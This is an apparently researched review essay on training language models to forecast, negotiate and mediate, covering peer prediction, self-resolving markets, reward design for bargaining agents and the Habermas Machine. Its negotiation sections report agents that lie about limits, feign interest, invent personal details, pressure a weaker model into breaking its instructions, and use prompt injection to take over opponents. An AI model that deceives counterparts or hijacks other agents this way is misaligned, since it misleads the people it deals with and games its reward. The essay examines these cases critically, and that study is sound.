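A second study came closer to that. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen accomplished forecasters estimated how 13 policies would change the number of COVID-19 deaths in the United States. The teams had no contact with each other but ranked the policies in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.83.

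They did much less well on the death toll itself. Their pooled median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the actual figure was just under 379,000. For 2021 they predicted about 110,000, but the country had just under 317,000 before October. They had allowed for some of this, since the actual 2020 figure was close to their 75th percentile. Still, two careful teams agreed closely about policies while their combined view of the pandemic was far too optimistic.

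Forecasters can rank policies correctly even if they forecast total deaths badly. Later research supported some of the ranking, including the low places for contact tracing and for a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people. But the forecasters ranked a three-week stay-at-home order as the best single policy, and several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders. Karger and colleagues point out that the order in their question was stricter than most that American states tried, so these studies are only a rough test of the ranking.

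They also asked the forecasters, anonymously, whether they had been honest. Of the 19 who completed the survey, 7 said they had sometimes departed from their exact beliefs, by about 15% on average. That distortion is modest, but these forecasters cared about their reputations for accuracy. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose using the method for long-range threats to humanity. They argue that it would be worth using even if the gains were modest and extended only one to five years ahead.

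### Paying for honesty without an answer key

The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, is a method for scoring people who might hide what they think. Each person answers a multiple-choice question and also predicts how many others will choose each answer. The score rewards accurate predictions and adds a bonus for choosing an answer that is more common than the group predicted.

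Suppose a survey asks officials whether they expect their country's pension system to fail by 2060. They typically predict that 30% will say yes, and 40% do. The bonus for each answer is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to its predicted share, which is ln(0.40/0.30), or about 0.29, for "yes" and ln(0.60/0.70), or about −0.15, for "no".

The scoring rewards honesty because people treat their own opinions as evidence about what others think. An official who expects the system to fail will usually think this view is more common than her colleagues do. She should therefore expect "yes" to be more common than the group predicts. The argument requires a large group whose members start from the same assumptions and expect each other to answer honestly.

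*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* tested the scoring on questionnaires that asked people which brand names and scientific terms they recognised. A third of the items didn't exist. The scoring heavily penalised people who claimed to recognise the fake ones, and paying people by their scores made them more truthful. However, people know whether they recognise a brand, whereas an official can be honest about pensions in 2060 and still have no idea what will happen.

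A self-resolving market is meant to get people to forecast honestly and to combine what they know. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a design in which forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and give their own. After each forecast, the market has a small chance of closing. The final forecast then stands in for the outcome, and most forecasters earn money according to how much they moved the market towards it.

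Suppose the market is at 50% and a forecaster moves it to 70%. If the final forecast is 80%, she earns

0.8 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.3/0.5) ≈ 0.17,

and if it is 40%, she loses about the same amount. If everyone simply repeats the same number, nobody improves on the previous forecast and nobody earns anything.

A forecaster near the end could try to sway the person whose forecast determines her pay, so the last few forecasters receive a flat fee instead. For everyone else, enough new information arrives before the close to make any one person's influence negligible. This design accommodates tacit knowledge better than reciprocal scoring does, because an expert can express a hunch as a number and later forecasters can take it into account if they trust her.

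Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is then an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by being dishonest if everyone else is honest. The proof assumes that the forecasters are rational, share the same starting beliefs and have information that is independent given the true outcome. If they have all read the same mistaken study, the last forecaster will be as misled as the first, and the market will pay them for converging on the mistake.

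The result is also purely theoretical, and its authors call for experiments. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) is sceptical of the simpler idea of letting an ordinary market pay out on its own final price. The review compares such a market to a bubble, because nothing ties its price to the outside world. It also discusses a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, which got 75% of the results right. The replications took so long that the organisers paid out on the final prices. But the traders had expected real results to decide their winnings, so their success isn't evidence for self-resolving markets.

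### Language models as one another's judges

Language models make all of these methods cheaper, because they can answer thousands of questions and predict one another's answers almost for free. Peer prediction is the general name for scoring people against their peers, where an answer earns credit if it helps predict others' answers.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) reports a test of three Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The scoring relied on a different model, with only 7 billion parameters, as the expert. Across 85 domains, the larger Llama models scored higher, and scores correlated positively with accuracy. This suggests that a weak judge can rank stronger models without knowing the answers.

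It is less clear that the scores would make a good training signal, because training ordinary models on them seemed to change them little. The test also used model size partly as a stand-in for the quality of reasoning. That is reasonable within one family of models, but it means the test partly compared the scores with another proxy.

Shared errors are a more serious problem for models than for people. Two human forecasters may read the same newspapers, but two language models may have learned from much of the same internet, and two copies of one model have learned from exactly the same text. If that text contains a popular mistake, each model's wrong answer predicts the other's well, so peer prediction would reward both.

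The safeguards in reciprocal scoring would also be weaker with AI models. Organisers can stop two friends from comparing notes by keeping the teams anonymous, but two copies of a model can match each other's answers without any contact if each gives its default answer. Using models from different developers should help, though how much depends on how different their training data are.

### Labels that predict one another

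Agreement can also come from a single model. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) start with unlabelled examples, such as worked solutions to maths problems, and search for the labels that, taken together, make the most sense to the model. A model that sees all the labels but one can usually predict the last if "true" and "false" match whether the solutions are correct, but not if the labels are random.

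The method scores a set of labels by how confidently the model predicts each one from all the others, minus a penalty for simple contradictions, such as labeling two different answers to the same problem "true". Without the penalty, the search could label everything "true", which would make the labels perfectly predictable but useless.

The search begins with about eight examples labeled at random. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label the model predicts is most likely, repairs any contradictions and keeps the change if the total score rises. It sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, especially early on, so that it doesn't get stuck with its first mistakes. The researchers then train the model on the resulting labels.

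On maths solutions and common misconceptions, training on these labels worked as well as training on the correct ones. On judging which of two responses was more helpful and harmless, it worked better than training on labels from crowdworkers. In another task, the model decided which of two blog posts a man had written. It was right 80% of the time, the same as when it was trained on true labels, while people were right 60% of the time.

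This is about as close as any of these methods comes to tacit skill. Nobody gave the model a rule for telling the posts apart, and people couldn't have supplied good labels. The model had already learned the skill from its training text, and the search only elicited it.

Wen and colleagues also used the method to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored about as well as one whose reward model was trained on human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on maths and coding. Another of Anthropic's existing reward models gave those scores, so they measure agreement with that model rather than with the company's users.

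The method can only find ideas that already stand out to the model. When the researchers invented a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and asked the model to judge which of two poems was better, it did no better than guessing. A negotiator's or legislator's sense of what matters is presumably less arbitrary, but the search can't favour it over another idea that organises the examples equally well.

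*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. These methods make a model's answers more probable as a set, given what it learned from its original training text. This helps when that text gave the model a good approximation of the process that produces the right answers. Otherwise, greater coherence may only make the model's mistakes more uniform.

That condition is hard to meet for long-range foresight. With common misconceptions, the model separated what is true from what people often say, but both were in the text it had read. That text contains only what people have predicted about 2060, not what happened. The labels that fit together best might then reflect what well-informed people usually predict, and the model would learn to predict the same things.

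## Negotiation: training on the value of the deal

Negotiations produce results much sooner than long-range forecasts do, but real deals lack a baseline to judge them against. Researchers therefore invent a buyer and a seller and give each a private value, which is the most the buyer can pay or the least the seller can accept. Each agent sees only its own value. The researchers know both, so a program can score any deal exactly.

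### What a price is worth to each side

Suppose a bicycle costs its seller 60 and is worth 100 to a buyer, and they agree on a price of 85. The seller gains 25 and the buyer gains 15, so together they gain 40. If the cost is *s*, the value is *b* and the price is *p*, the seller gains *p* − *s*, the buyer gains *b* − *p*, and the total is *b* − *s*. The total doesn't depend on the price because raising the price only shifts gains from the buyer to the seller.

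The reward could be either side's gain or the total of both, but each of these measures leaves something out. Suppose the seller could have got 75 by describing the bicycle accurately but got 85 by inventing a rival bidder.

| What the seller does | Price | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describes the bicycle accurately | 75 | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Invents a rival bidder | 85 | 25 | 15 | 40 |
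| Invents a rival bidder, and the buyer leaves | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If training rewards an agent only for the seller's gain, lying can reduce the reward only by driving the buyer away. The lie earns more on average than honesty if it works more than 60% of the time, and training will then make such lies more common.

Training on the total removes that incentive, since both deals are worth 40. But the total would also be 40 if the buyer paid 99, and few people would want an agent to pay that much on their behalf. Most developers therefore train on one side's gain, usually expressed as a share of the total (25/40, or 62.5%, for this seller), so that a deal over a cheap book counts as much as one over an expensive bicycle.

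Sometimes no deal is worth making. If the bicycle were worth only 50 to the buyer, any sale would leave the two sides 10 worse off in total, so they should walk away. Neither side can be sure whether a good deal exists, because each has a reason to misstate its limit. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when both values are private, no set of rules can guarantee every worthwhile trade while also keeping both sides honest, leaving neither worse off and needing no outside money.

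### Two earlier systems

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis and colleagues (2017) trained small neural networks to divide a few items that each side valued differently. The networks first imitated conversations between people, then practised against each other for points. When both learned at once, their messages drifted away from normal English, since the points depended only on who got what and didn't require readable language. The researchers limited the drift by letting only one network learn. Some networks also feigned interest in a worthless item so that they could later give it up as a concession.

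Meta's Cicero (2022) reached human-level play in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players make and break alliances by talking. Its developers combined a language model with a separate planning module that proposed joint moves, so the messages were based on a plan. More recent systems mostly use a single language model trained to both plan and write the messages.

### A buyer that learned to haggle

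Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a buyer with 30 billion parameters. It bargained over 802 real Amazon products with a seller built on the same model, and the training used no human ratings or example dialogues. If the buyer's budget is *B*, the seller's cost is *C* and the final price is *P*, the buyer's reward is

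(*B* − *P*) / |*B* − *C*|.

The buyer of the bicycle would get 15/40, or 0.375. A failed negotiation earns 0, and offering more than the budget earns −1. The researchers also blocked any sale below the seller's cost, so the buyer couldn't succeed by confusing the seller.

The buyer's behaviour went through four phases over 60 rounds of training. It began by offering almost its whole budget, and in the first 12 rounds it learned to open much lower. In rounds 12 to 20 it opened so low that sellers kept refusing, and the conversations grew longer while the number of deals fell. It then raised its opening offers slightly, and deals recovered. From round 30 its offers fell again, but this time it kept the seller talking and still closed about 90% of the possible deals.

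The researchers then tested it on 128 new products with several kinds of seller. The table gives the average reward of the trained buyer, the same model before training, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with its reasoning set to high.

| Seller | Trained buyer | Untrained buyer | GPT-5.4 as buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default instructions | 0.77 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.4 (not used in training) | 0.41 | −0.27 | 0.18 |
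| Told to beg | 0.70 | −0.02 | 0.38 |
| Told to insult and threaten | 0.50 | −0.16 | 0.13 |
| Told to refuse nearly everything | 0.12 | −0.37 | 0.00 |

The trained buyer did best against every seller, including the one it hadn't faced in training, so it didn't just memorise one opponent's habits. But the hostile sellers were only instructed to be unpleasant. Sellers trained to find this buyer's weaknesses would be a harder test.

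The buyer also closed only 75% of its negotiations against GPT-5.4, whereas GPT-5.4 closed 91% as the buyer. If the lost deals were worth as much as the others, the two sides together gained about 18% less. The buyer still more than doubled its own reward, which didn't include this loss.

### Learning when to walk away

Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, studied a similar game but included many cases in which no price would suit both sides. They began with a tournament of 15,000 negotiations between five models from 2025 or earlier. OpenAI's o3 did best. As a seller, it opened at about three times its cost, compared with about twice for the others, and then conceded fastest. It took 77% of the surplus and closed 96% of the possible deals. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer and got the smallest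 share of the surplus (24%), yet it also closed the fewest deals (86%).

Next, the researchers trained two small models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, first to imitate transcripts of DeepSeek-R1 bargaining with itself. They then trained the models through practice against GPT-4.1, measuring the outcome mainly by the models' share of the surplus.

Imitation made the models much tougher negotiators. The smaller one's share as a buyer against GPT-4.1 rose from 22% to 41%. Against o3-mini, which neither stage used, it rose from 11% to 36%. The gains carried over to this new opponent and to items at every price level, although the game itself stayed the same. In the navigation experiment that Lambert describes, imitation failed as soon as the task changed. The drawback of imitation here was that the larger model, as a seller, closed only 49% of its possible deals with GPT-4.1, down from 97%.

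Reinforcement learning undid most of this. The larger seller's deal rate rose to 99%, but the shares of the surplus fell back to roughly where they had started. Bergemann and colleagues blame the reward, which was positive for a profitable deal and zero for both walking away and closing a deal at a loss, so training gave the model no reason to prefer walking away. When no profitable deal existed, the smaller seller still sold to o3-mini 4% of the time before training, 0.25% after imitation and 6.5% after reinforcement learning. The larger one almost never did.

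That explanation doesn't fully explain the smaller buyer's results against GPT-4.1. Its share fell from 41% to 20% during reinforcement learning with no rise in its deal rate, so it was earning less of the surplus it was meant to maximise. The reward also included points for correct formatting and consistent offers, which may have weakened the training signal for surplus. The researchers describe the work as a pilot study.

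A third team, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), avoided the question in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* by setting the scores so that leaving without a deal was always worse than accepting any contract. A seller scored from 0 for its worst possible contract to 1 for its best, and −0.3 for no deal.

| Study | Good deal | Bad deal | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Up to 1 | Down to −1 | 0 |
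| Bergemann and colleagues | Up to 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tabacof and Joglekar | Up to 1 | 0 at worst | −0.3 |

Only the first of these payoffs gives an agent a reason to walk away from a bad deal, and it seems to have worked. The buyer exceeded its budget in 10% of negotiations before training and 0.1% afterwards. The studies used different models and roles, so the comparison is imperfect, but the change is easy to make, and Bergemann and colleagues recommend something similar.

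### Creating value and taking it

When two sides negotiate only over price, one side's gain is the other's loss. When they negotiate over several issues, they can also create value by trading one for another. Suppose early delivery costs a seller 5 and is worth 20 to the buyer. If the buyer pays 10 extra for it, the seller is 5 better off and the buyer is 10 better off. Negotiators call such trading logrolling, and it depends on finding out what the other side cares about.

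Tabacof and Joglekar built this into their game. Each contract had 7 to 10 terms, and each side had its own private weights for them. They trained four models from Google's Gemma 4 family, with 2.3 to 31 billion parameters, to bargain as sellers with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini. They then tested each seller in 1,152 negotiations with two buyers that weren't used in training, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra.

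At the same learning rate, which sets how much each update changes the model, training raised the score by 0.001 for the smallest seller, 0.023 and 0.063 for the next two, and 0.078 for the largest. The low gains don't show that small models can't learn to negotiate, because tripling the learning rate raised the second-smallest seller's gain from 0.023 to 0.089, the largest gain of all. The researchers trained each version only once, so some of these differences may be luck.

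The 12-billion-parameter seller, trained at the higher rate, scored 0.601, up from 0.525 before training. It had already outscored Claude Sonnet 5 (0.515) and GPT-5.6-Terra (0.504) in the same role before training. On used-car sales, a kind of contract the researchers had left out of training, most of the gains were too small to distinguish from chance.

For the two largest sellers at the original learning rate, the buyer's losses equalled 88% and 93% of the seller's gains, so training had mostly taught them to take more from the buyer. At the tripled rate, the buyer's losses equalled only about half of the seller's gains, and the two sides' combined score rose. Both runs rewarded the seller's own utility, which counts value taken from the buyer and newly created value equally, so which one the model learns can depend on a technical setting such as the learning rate.

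### The opponent as part of the signal

When a program calculates the payoff, the agent has no reward model to fool, but it can still exploit the particular opponents it trains against. Tabacof and Joglekar trained another copy of their smallest seller at ten times the original rate. Its average score rose by 0.050, but the average hid several problems. Most of the improvement came against GPT-5.6-Terra, which belongs to the same family as the buyers the seller had trained against. The seller also began more than half of its turns with "I appreciate", and 92% of its turns contained scraps of computer code.

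In self-play, one model plays both sides, so its opponent improves along with it. This worked very well in chess and Go, but Wang, Luo and colleagues found in *Breaking the Impasse* (2026) that it tends to stall in games played in open-ended language. As they trained a 4-billion-parameter model on a trading game, its conversations became longer and its training reward rose, but its win rate against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0, collapsed.

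This happens partly because the model learns from the difference between each result and the recent average for that role. A win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. If the model settles into one way of playing and every game ends in a draw, the difference is zero, so the model learns nothing even if it is playing badly.

Wang and colleagues' remedy tracks a fast and a slow running average of the results. If the two agree and nearly all games end the same way, the method treats training as stuck. At full strength, it then subtracts the highest average so far from the common result and the lowest from any rare result. For example, if those averages are 0.3 and −0.2 and nearly every game is a draw, a draw counts as −0.3 instead of 0 and a rare win as 1.2 instead of 1. This pushes the model to try something else.

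With this change, the model won 32% of its trading games against GPT-5.1 and two Gemini models, compared with 21% for the best other training method. In a second game, about splitting a sum of money, it won 34% instead of 28%. These gains are substantial, but the method rewards rare results without checking whether the model played well to get them.

The scoring also changes what the model learns. In the trading game, the player with the more valuable collection at the end wins. A trade that adds 10 to the value of each player's collection doesn't help either of them win, so the model isn't rewarded for the kind of deal that good negotiators look for. Self-play on wins and losses would therefore be a poor way to train a model to negotiate with a supplier.

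### Bluffs and false claims

One transcript that Liu and colleagues published shows what a surplus reward can encourage. The model had a budget of $56 to buy a product listed at $70. Before training, it opened at $50 and went straight to $56 when the seller objected. After training, it opened at $10, moved to $25 and then offered $30, adding "I can go no higher." The seller accepted. The statement was false, since the model could have offered $26 more, and its hidden reasoning described the move as a way to create pressure.

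Liu and colleagues call this persuasion. Plenty of people bluff about their limits when they haggle, and many would see nothing wrong with it. But in every reward above, a false claim raises the score as much as a true one if it improves the price equally, and this applies to lies about the condition of the goods as well as to bluffs. The transcript is a single example, so it shows that this training can produce false claims but not how often it does.

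An agent can also profit from another model's weaknesses without lying. In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, o3 as a buyer got GPT-4.1, a weaker model, to break its instructions and sell below its own cost in 11.5% of the cases where no profitable deal existed. It did this by keeping up the pressure, though nobody had trained it for this game.

### Agents bargaining for people

The evidence so far comes from simulated buyers and sellers, but businesses already use automated negotiators. Walmart adopted software from Pactum in 2022 to renegotiate supplier contracts that its staff couldn't have handled one by one.

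*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports on a large competition, run from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to find out which negotiating approaches work. The 253 entrants, from more than 50 countries, wrote instructions for GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, rather than training a model. The resulting agents negotiated with each other about 120,000 times over a chair, a lease and a job offer. The competition therefore came close to testing what people can put into words about negotiating.

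Agents with friendlier instructions reached more deals, which earned them more points in the negotiations with several issues. But when they reached a deal, they got slightly worse terms than colder agents, while dominant agents claimed more of the value. Liu and colleagues' buyer faced the same trade-off during its deadlock and eventually found a way to be demanding without driving sellers away.

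Some effective tactics had little to do with negotiating. One was prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a message to take control of the model that reads it. An agent rewarded for surplus would score very well by taking over its opponent, and this is a much clearer case of reward hacking than bluffing is. The winning entry combined textbook preparation with methods specific to AI.

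In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let AI agents trade their belongings. Claude interviewed each person for under ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each agent got a budget of $100. The agents bargained without consulting the employees again. In the version of the experiment where employees exchanged the actual goods, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

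Anthropic also ran parallel versions in which some people had Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time, and others had the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. On average, Opus got $2.68 more when it sold an item and paid $2.45 less when it bought one. The median price was $12. Opus sold one broken bicycle for $65, and Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference after Anthropic accounted for people's asking prices.

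These agents hadn't trained on surplus in this market, but they still made things up. While arranging for a colleague to spend a day with someone's dog, one of them said it had replied slowly because it was busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects that the model had slipped into playing a human. The invention was harmless, but training that rewarded the value of the deal would not have discouraged it.

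### How much of negotiation this covers

The trained agents have learned a real skill. Without being told when to hold firm or how far to drop its opening offer, Liu and colleagues' buyer worked out a strategy that succeeded against sellers it had never met. The tactics also resemble what works for people. Bergemann and colleagues cite a study of more than 25 million negotiations on eBay, in which patient buyers got lower prices and experienced traders captured more of the surplus. But the agents learned to haggle with strangers they will never meet again, and many negotiations are between parties who know each other or will meet again.

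In all of these training games, the episode ends with the deal, so a seller who lies about a rival bidder faces no consequences afterward. A human negotiator may accept a worse price to keep a supplier's trust, but that looks like a mistake when the only score is surplus. Some of the *Project Deal* volunteers did care about relationships after the deal, including one who asked his agent to be nice because the buyers would be his coworkers.

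Developers could add some of this to the payoff. They could have the same agents meet repeatedly and remember their last deal, so that an agent caught lying would get worse deals later. The MIT competition scored agents partly on the impression they left, using a questionnaire that the opposing agent filled in. Those ratings correlated at 0.54 with people's ratings, so they carry some information. But training on them would bring back a judge that an agent can learn to flatter.

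Supplying the agent's own interests is harder. A simulated seller receives exact weights for every term of the contract, while a real client may not know what she wants until she sees an offer. After the short interviews in *Project Deal*, one agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had. Even when language models can work out what the other side wants, they often fail to turn this into a profitable trade, according to research that Tabacof and Joglekar cite.

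Training an agent to know when to walk away has a similar gap. A penalty for bad deals can teach an agent to respect a limit, but the training games provide that limit as a number. A person selling a house has to set the limit by estimating what the next buyer might offer, which is a large part of the skill. Economic theory can help where researchers have already solved the game. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compares purchasing agents with the theoretical equilibrium, the strategies that neither side could improve on given what it can infer from the other's offers. This comparison shows whether an agent created value, handed it to the other side or destroyed it by stalling or accepting a loss, but it requires researchers to know both sides' payoffs.

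Asking the clients how their agents did wouldn't reliably fill these gaps. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, the *Project Deal* volunteers gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people represented by Opus in one mixed version and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred Haiku's results. A reward model trained on the fairness ratings would have learned almost nothing about which agent was the better negotiator, although the difference was clear in the prices.

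## Compromise: training a mediator on people's approval

Researchers at Google DeepMind have trained AI mediators on people's reactions to draft agreements. People write down their opinions, a language model drafts a statement on behalf of the whole group, and the researchers use the group's reactions to improve the drafts. These reactions measure whether people approve of a statement, not whether it is a good or fair compromise.

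### Turning opinions into a statement

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues built the earlier of the two main systems, described in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022). They recruited 3,211 people in the United Kingdom and put them in 746 small groups. Each person wrote an opinion on a political question, such as whether to lower speed limits. Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, then drafted statements for the group. Everyone rated the drafts from 1 to 7 for quality and for how much they agreed with them.

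The researchers trained the drafting model to imitate drafts that people had rated highly for quality. They ignored the agreement ratings at this stage so that the model would keep producing a range of positions. They used those ratings to train a reward model that predicts, from a draft and one person's opinion, how much that person would agree with the draft. Most reward models predict what a typical rater would prefer.

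For a new question, the system writes 16 drafts and predicts how much each group member would agree with each one. It combines the predictions into a group score for each draft and shows people the highest-scoring one. Over 70% of the time, groups agreed more with these statements than with ones from the same model without the extra training.

To check whether the system had achieved this just by writing pleasant text that anyone would accept, the researchers left some people's opinions out without telling them. Those people's agreement ratings were about half a point lower than everyone else's, but their quality ratings were much the same. So the statements depended on what the particular members of the group had written.

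Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) developed this into the Habermas Machine in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions will come to agree. Their experiments involved 5,734 people, usually in groups of five.

People again begin by writing their opinions in private. The machine writes 16 drafts, a reward model predicts how each person would rank them, and a voting rule picks a winner from the predicted rankings. The machine repeats this to get several winners, which the people then rank themselves. Each person writes a private critique of the top statement, the machine writes new drafts that take the critiques into account, and the group votes again. Finally, everyone chooses between the original statement and the revised one. The process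 takes about 15 minutes per question, and the participants never talk to each other.

### The machine against human mediators

To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues set up 75 groups of six and picked one person in each at random to be the mediator. They trained the mediators to write group statements and promised them a bonus for every statement the group preferred. The other members preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time.

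That is a modest lead over people who weren't professional mediators. The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words against 105, and people tended to rate longer statements higher. But people still agreed more with the machine's statements after the researchers accounted for length.

The critiques improved the statements further. In three rounds of experiments, people chose the revised statement over the original between 64% and 68% of the time. They might have done so only because they had put work into the revision, so the researchers ran another experiment with 245 people. Everyone wrote critiques, but the machine received them for only some of the statements it wrote. People ranked those statements higher, so the critiques must have contained useful information.

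In a later assessment, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) attribute most of the machine's success to the simulated election, in which the reward model predicts the votes. They also report that this small reward model did better than a much larger general-purpose model that hadn't been trained on people's rankings. This suggests that the reward model learned something from the rankings about what people will accept that models don't learn from general text. The larger model dates from 2024, though, and a current one might do as well as the reward model.

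The process also changed some people's minds. Tessler and colleagues measured a group's agreement as the share of people on one side of a question minus the share on the other, so a group split four to one scores 60 points. Agreement rose by about 8 points on average. In the first of the three rounds of experiments, the share of groups that agreed unanimously went from 22.8% to 38.6%. Another 372 people only read and rated each other's opinions, and their groups didn't converge. When a human mediator's statement won, groups seemed to converge about as much as they did with the machine's. The effect may therefore come from this kind of mediation rather than from the use of AI.

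The researchers repeated the exercise with 200 people representative of the British population. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Opinions on Brexit didn't move. Groups were no more likely to shift towards a position when more of the machine's statements leaned that way, which is some evidence that the machine's bias didn't cause the shifts.

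However, this exercise left out the expert testimony that real citizens' assemblies include, and the machine doesn't check facts. If everyone in a group starts with the same false belief, the machine may write it into the statement, and training on approval ratings would not discourage this.

### Whose approval counts

The system has to combine several people's reactions into one choice. Suppose three people rate statement S1 at 7, 7 and 1, and statement S2 at 5, 4 and 5.

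| Rule | S1 (7, 7, 1) | S2 (5, 4, 5) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rating | 5.00 | 4.67 | S1 |
| Product of ratings | 49 | 100 | S2 |
| Lowest rating | 1 | 4 | S2 |
| Majority vote | 2 votes | 1 vote | S1 |

Two people love S1 and the third is appalled by it, while all three find S2 acceptable or close to it. To choose the better compromise, someone has to decide how much one person's strong objection should count against two people's enthusiasm. More data won't settle this, because everyone's ratings are already known.

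Bakker and colleagues place the first three rules on a single scale. If *u*₁ to *u*ₙ are the predicted ratings of *n* people, the group's score is

*W* = [(*u*₁^(1−α) + … + *u*ₙ^(1−α)) / *n*]^(1/(1−α)).

The number α sets how strongly the rule penalizes inequality. When α is 0, the formula gives the mean. As α approaches 1, it gives the same ranking as the product, and as α grows without limit, it approaches the lowest rating. In the example, the choice switches from S1 to S2 when α is about 0.3, so even a mild penalty changes the result.

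In practice, the choice of rule made no reliable difference. The researchers selected statements by the mean, the product or the lowest rating, and had people rate the results. None of the rules did better than the others on the measure it was meant to maximize. If anything, the least satisfied person was slightly happier with the statements chosen by the mean.

Bakker and colleagues suggest that the drafts chosen by the mean were already good for dissenters. It is also possible that 16 drafts from one model seldom include a pair as different as S1 and S2, so any sensible rule would select a similar draft. The rule would matter more for a group with sharper conflicts or a model that wrote more varied drafts.

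Another problem with ratings is that people can exaggerate. If the third person in the example rates S2 at 7 instead of 5, its mean rises to 5.33 and it beats S1. Tessler and colleagues give this as a reason to be wary of comparing the strength of different people's preferences. The Habermas Machine uses rankings, so exaggerating in this way wouldn't help. But people could still misstate their opinions to influence the drafts, and the 2026 assessment says that some might learn to do this after using the machine several times.

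### Protecting the minority

The Habermas Machine's voting rule, the Schulze method, compares statements in pairs by how many people prefer one to the other. Its designers chose it because nearly identical drafts can't split the vote and let a less popular one win. But it is a majority rule, so it would choose S1.

Tessler and colleagues therefore checked how much the final statements reflected minority opinions. They converted each text into a list of numbers and placed it on a line between agreement and disagreement with the question. They then estimated how much weight each side's opinions had in the group statement. The minority made up 29% of a group on average and had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, in proportion to its size. After the critiques, its weight rose to 0.36.

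This is good evidence that the machine doesn't just write down what the majority thinks. But it measures only how far a statement leans to one side, not whether the statement addresses the minority's reasons. People's views also moved towards the majority somewhat more often than away from it. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of the discussions that began with a disagreement, and the minority in 20% to 26%.

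Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* that an average also doesn't protect any particular group. In their example, a model writes 99 neutral drafts and one draft that insults a minority. If people see the neutral drafts as interchangeable and a slight majority prefers the insult, the Schulze method chooses the insult. The feature that stops similar drafts from splitting the vote also makes the 99 neutral drafts count for no more than one.

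Chooi and colleagues propose giving every subgroup veto power in proportion to its size. For example, 30% of the people can block a statement if they all prefer more than 70% of the possible statements to it. In the earlier example, even a small minority could block the insult, because its members prefer the other 99 drafts.

One way to apply this is to let people take turns striking out the drafts they like least. With five people and 16 drafts, each person could strike out three, which would leave one. That draft might not be anyone's favourite, but nobody would get one of the three they liked least.

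The protection the veto gives a minority depends heavily on which drafts the model writes. If half of them insulted the minority, a minority of 20% couldn't block them all, because its members would prefer only half of the drafts to any given insulting one. Whoever chooses the model therefore has some influence over that protection, and Chooi and colleagues say the source of the drafts has to be broadly acceptable to the voters.

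The researchers tested their approach on preferences that ChatGPT generated for imaginary people. The Schulze method sometimes chose statements that fell well short of the veto standard. Language models asked to write a common-ground statement usually came close to that standard, but did much worse when they weren't properly matched to the population. The test shows that the Schulze method can fail minorities, but not how often it does, because real people may react differently from imaginary ones.

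A fair voting rule also needs accurate predictions of how people would vote. The 2026 assessment warns that a reward model may misread people who write in non-standard English or struggle to express themselves, which would reduce their influence even if the rule is fair. The assessment suggests showing people the predictions so they can correct any errors.

### What people approve of

Tessler and colleagues had some evidence that, in small groups, mediating by approval did not lead to empty statements, which is a common worry about the method. A separate set of 155 people judged the machine's statements to be clearer and more informative than the human mediators'. Their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority view. The researchers accept that seeking approval from very large groups might produce "short, bland statements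 that say little of substance".

For larger groups, the 2026 assessment proposes working in stages. A thousand residents could sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the machine would look for common ground at each table, then within each cluster of ten tables, and finally across the clusters. People could inspect the statements at every stage, which would make the process easier to check. However, a view held by one person in ten could be outnumbered at every table and disappear before the later stages.

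Even an informative statement can give someone very little of what they wanted. Bakker and colleagues picked one example at random from the questions that divided people. One participant wanted lower speed limits to reduce pollution and deaths, another wanted lower limits in some built-up areas, and a third was mostly happy with the current limits. The machine-generated statement was that the current limits were appropriate, and that there should be stricter enforcement near schools and more education about how fast driving affects fuel use and pollution.

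The statement is specific and mentions pollution, but the person who wanted lower limits got an awareness campaign instead. A high rating from him would not have shown whether he thought this was a fair trade or was just pleased to see his concern mentioned.

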